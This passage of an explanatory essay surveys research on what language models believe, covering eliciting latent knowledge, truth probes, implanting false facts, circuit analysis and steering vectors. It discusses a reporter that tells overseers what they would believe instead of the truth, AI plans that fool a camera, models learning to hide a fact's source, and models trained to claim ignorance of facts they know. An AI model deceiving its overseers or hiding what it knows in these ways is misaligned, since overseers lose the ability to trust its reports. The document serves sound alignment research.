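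McCormick also trained neural networks on simulated crosses and tested them on this second cross. Among the networks with nearly the best test scores, the average disagreement fell from 0.095 to 0.029 when the training data included several labeled kinds of cross. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the networks given the varied data had been trained on the second cross. But that also supports his point, since the networks were of the same kind and the data made the difference.

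McCormick thinks language models make the problem worse because they can turn incompatible explanations into one fluent story. He wants anyone who claims to have found a mechanism to state their assumptions, name at least one result that would refute the claim, and report the rival explanations that remain.

McCormick partly accepts the strongest objection, that larger data sets will reveal the true mechanism without all this effort. More data of the same kind can't help, but a larger collection often includes new settings, new measurements and the results of interventions, which can. This concession is considerable because the text that language models train on includes reports of many experiments. Richens and Everitt also argue that training an agent in many environments encourages it to learn a causal model. Developers may therefore get data that separate rival models without planning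 to. McCormick says they should then find out which data distinguished the true mechanism from its rivals and test the result, instead of assuming that scale was enough.

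## Finding out what a model believes when its answers are right

McCormick knew which cross to test his networks on, so he could show that they disagreed. With a large language model, people may not have a distinguishing input, or may not know the right answer to it. They might instead ask the model what it believes, or examine its internal activity.

### Does a language model have beliefs?

A language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word, though some skeptics disagree. A bookmaker who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about horses, and keeping track of what is true might similarly help a model predict text. Experiments have to show whether it does.

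Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its behavior well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine language models against this standard in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The models had to screen patients for kidney disease, spot the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predict the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, and each case had 16 separate prompts, of which three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision.

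Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

log odds of yes = α + β × (log odds of z),

where β is positive, so a higher z always makes yes more likely. For example, a bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). A model with z = 0.3 should accept the bet when r is 4, because the threshold is 20 percent, and refuse it when r is 2, because the threshold is 33 percent. If the model's belief is coherent, a value of z estimated from some of its answers should predict the others.

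For the most capable models, predictions based on a single hidden number put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would get 50 percent. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't help. With the best models, just asking for a probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Weaker models often changed their decision when the same choice was presented as a bet, but the strongest ones rarely did.

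Some of these beliefs came more from a particular conversation than from the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

So the answers of capable models fit together well, at least for one-off questions with two possible outcomes. But if a model always answered as a typical doctor would, its answers could also fit a single number, and that number would describe the doctor's belief.

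### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explore this problem with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan. People's judgments of these videos determine which plan it carries out. A plan might look good because it keeps the diamond safe, or because it lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the AI predicts the video in the second case by working out what the thief will do, its internal activity contains the information that the diamond is gone, but the video doesn't.

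The developers therefore train another part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" using the AI's internal activity. They can give it correct answers only for situations they understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers perfectly:

- The direct translator finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
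- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so they have the same loss in training. They differ only when a plan would fool the person. If 1 percent of the training answers were wrong, training would favor the human simulator, because it can match every answer, while a direct translator that is always right matches only 99 percent.

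Christiano and colleagues want a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it would produce the human simulator. Such a situation shows that the method can fail, but not how often it would.

### Better answers to train on

One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers for training. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss the trick, so a reporter that simulates this observer will answer incorrectly. But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person who checks all 100. That reporter would match every training answer, but would still be wrong if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

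AI assistants could teach people enough science to understand such attacks. However, gradient descent might find useful patterns with much less effort than anyone would need to explain them. People would then have to put far more effort into understanding the AI than into training it, or accept that it would sometimes use facts they didn't know.

A more speculative idea is to search for the change to people's own picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This might give them everything the AI has learned. But the best picture for making predictions might describe only atoms, not diamonds or thieves. People using it could predict the video and still not know which arrangements of atoms mean the diamond is in the room.

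### Penalties that favor the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues also consider changing the reporter's inductive bias by adding a penalty to its loss that would be harder for the human simulator to avoid.

A penalty on complexity might work because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may have to grow with the AI. If simulating a person takes a million numbers and the dictionary takes 10,000, the penalty favors the direct translator. If the AI represents the room atom by atom and the dictionary takes ten million, the penalty favors the human simulator.

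A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues find it more promising. The direct translator can reuse the AI's own work, which might remain an advantage as the AI grows. But if the training questions are easy enough, simulating a person's reasoning about them may be quicker than searching through a huge AI.

Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on results the AI computes late. The AI can work out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so the direct translator can answer earlier. But suppose the thief rigs the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the AI has predicted the rigging, it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, though it can't yet tell whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be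 safe or people are sure to think so would match the training answers and finish sooner than the direct translator.

The human simulator could also work with almost any AI that predicts videos, while a dictionary fits only one, so developers could penalize reporters that work with many different AIs. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by checking which AI it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if that AI is the wrong one. This check adds little complexity if the right AI has a short description.

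Finally, people could compare the reporter's answers across situations. If two break-ins are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, it is probably simulating a person. But training the reporter to pass such comparisons might produce one that gives whatever answers pass. Christiano and colleagues suspect that finding such answers would sometimes be easier than translating honestly, but they say their argument is far from conclusive.

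### Implanting false beliefs

The vault is imaginary, and it is hard to check a test for beliefs on a real model without knowing what the model believes. Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by trying to give a model a false belief and then seeing what the tests find. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, by three methods:

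- Prompting, using the most effective of 20 persuasive instructions.
- Model editing, which changes selected weights directly so that a subject leads to a new answer.
- Training on 40,000 invented documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Only the last is ordinary learning. Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it stuck to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity represented the fact as true. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model applied it, they asked for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. To challenge the model, they told it that its training had included something false, or had another AI argue against the fact for four turns.

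The internal test used a probe, a simple formula for reading some property from a network's internal activity. A truth probe is usually a weighted sum of that activity. Researchers record the network's activity on statements they know to be true or false, and choose the weights that best separate the two groups. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network, unlike the inductive bias probe that Vafa and colleagues used on orbits.

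| Method | Related tasks | Direct challenges | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually used the false fact | Often gave it up | Usually rated it true |
| Model editing | Rarely used it | Did poorly | Did poorly |
| Invented documents | Usually used it | Usually kept to it | Usually rated it true |

Even the documents worked less well for the most absurd claims. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text, so no single degree of belief would predict both answers.

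In a test with another model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did almost nothing to correct the implanted beliefs. One answer included the common recommendation of 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed every false event dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated shortly before then. The original data contained nothing that contradicted the later events, so the model had no basis for treating them as false.

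Even if a probe separates the false facts from the true ones, the model may still believe the false ones. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement was.

### Beliefs that the training text doesn't state

Training can also instil a belief that the training text hardly mentions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Someone who feels incapable, for example, might think they should have planned for the delay. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions.

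A model could fit these reactions by learning only their wording, by becoming more negative in general, or by acquiring the belief behind them. To tell these apart, the researchers used a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. It included topics that the training didn't cover, such as how people cope with problems and what they remember.

On these untrained matters, the models chose the reply for the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent before training. General negativity doesn't explain this, because when a model chose one of the three replies with the same tone as its training, it picked the one for the trained belief about half the time, while tone alone would predict a third. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Training on neutral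 reactions didn't produce the same shifts.

The models trained on reactions that follow from believing they are incapable also said "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly, three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. So a model's failure to answer doesn't prove that it lacks the information.

Still, the models chose the trained belief less than half the time, so it is better to say that they leaned toward it than that they firmly held it. On the questionnaire, their judgments about other people changed by similar amounts to their judgments about themselves.

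### Facts supplied in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues' method requires new training for every false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever fact appeared in a marked field of its prompt. They invented about 10,000 false facts and trained the model on documents that each assumed one of them, with that fact placed in the marked field before the document.

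They then put new false facts in the field and measured the belief rate, the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up the false fact more readily than models trained on thousands of documents about that one fact.

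Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that activity at a middle layer makes a model more likely to produce. When the original model processed text based on a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up strongly. In the trained model, they showed up no more than they did for true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't just answering as if the false facts were true.

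Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source, which raised the belief rate further. But a model that believes the fact would earn the same reward as one that has learned to hide the fact's source, much as a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to reach the corner earn the same reward when the cheese is always in the corner. They accept that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust.

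### What a truth probe finds

Training a truth probe raises the same problem as training a reporter. People can label only the statements they know about, and among those, the true ones are nearly always the widely believed ones. A probe that detected wide belief would pass most tests and fail on the statements where people most need help. Probes can also fail in simpler ways. On the language model LLaMA 30b, probes trained on plain statements did well on other plain statements, but most did worse than chance on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

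Some researchers avoid labels by looking for a pattern that obeys the rules of probability. If a probe gives a statement a probability of 0.9, for example, it should give the statement's negation 0.1. But other properties obey this rule too. For any statement x,

P(x is true and widely believed) + P(x is false or not widely believed) = 1.

A probe that detected "true and widely believed" could therefore pass the test as easily as one that detected truth.

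### One small network, thousands of explanations

Researchers can try to work out the whole method a network uses instead of reading a single property. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network whose neurons and connections carry out a particular task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives a unique explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

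One network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output. Its task was to answer 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, was 1. Among the ways to do this are

(A or B) and not (A and B),

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

The researchers tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of about 536 per circuit that fit the neurons' activity. That makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

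They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for neurons that matched the steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the method, made the corresponding change in the network, and counted the match as perfect if the outputs always agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

As networks grew from two to five neurons per layer, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though going beyond four tasks made no clear difference.

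This underdetermination is milder than the kind a learner faces. The researchers know every weight and can calculate what the network will do with any input, so they are only unsure which simpler description to give. Some of the descriptions may also be true together, since a network could contain two circuits that can each do the task. The removal test shows that a circuit can do the task on its own, but not that the complete network relies on it.

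Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network. People who want a unique explanation will need stricter tests, such as requiring it to account for the neurons it leaves out.

### Neurons in pretrained models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in small pretrained language models from three families. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model answered the easier question of who the main character is. The model then preferred "Simba".

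The procedure changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never changed it. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the Lion King question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test.

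Another experiment shows how easy it is to misread what a group of neurons does. A model had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons seem to supply a steady signal that the model needs for all these questions, although the zeroing result alone could easily suggest that they store information about the capital.

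### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. To make a model more formal, for example, they might take its average activity on prompts that ask for formal writing and subtract its average activity on prompts that ask for casual writing. Adding the resulting vector may make the model more formal even if the model doesn't use that vector to represent formality.

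Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many other vectors would have the same effect. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output scores is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the later layers respond. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

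Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two internal numbers. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4) to them raises the sum by one, though the three vectors point in different directions.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if a vector with no effect exists. One of the models studied has 2,048 internal numbers at each layer and more than 100,000 possible output tokens, so every nonzero vector might affect at least one token slightly. Also, a vector that has no effect with one prompt may have an effect with another.

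Their experiment doesn't settle this. Adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and humor hardly changed the models' scores for these traits. But the random vectors alone produced scores 95 to 102 percent as high as the real steering vectors did. The scores came mainly from counting certain kinds of words, and many were already near the maximum, so the scoring probably couldn't detect much difference between steering and no steering.

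### How internal evidence narrows the candidates

Evidence from inside a model can be useful even if it fits several explanations, because it may rule out others or make them less likely. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to compare models that role-played historical figures, such as Darwin, with models that showed emergent misalignment, which is broad misalignment after narrow training. They scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, and measured how far training moved the readings for false statements toward 1. They also challenged the models on false statements and asked questions whose answers depended on those statements.

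| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift on the truth scale | Defended the false statement | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last two models defended false statements about equally often, but the probe's readings shifted more than twice as far in the second. So the probe detected a difference that the challenges alone would not have revealed. It may not be a difference in belief, because the misaligned model was tested on different statements than the role-players, and Sturgeon and colleagues note that the probe might track something like how likely a statement is to appear in text.

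They also found that prompting a model to play a character hardly changed how it represented the truth. By contrast, the ordinary truth probe of Slocum and colleagues gave wrong readings when prompts argued for a particular fact. A probe's reading may therefore mean different things in different settings.

In the vault example, even an imperfect internal reading could help. Suppose the direct translator and the human simulator are equally likely, and a reading would appear in 80 percent of direct translators and 20 percent of human simulators. Finding it would raise the odds of the direct translator to 4 to 1, while more training answers of the usual kind would leave them even. A second, independent reading of the same quality would raise the odds to 16 to 1. Researchers would have to estimate the percentages from models whose beliefs they knew, such as models with implanted beliefs. They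 would also have to keep the reading out of training, because if they trained the reporter until the reading always appeared, both kinds would show it and finding it would leave the odds even.
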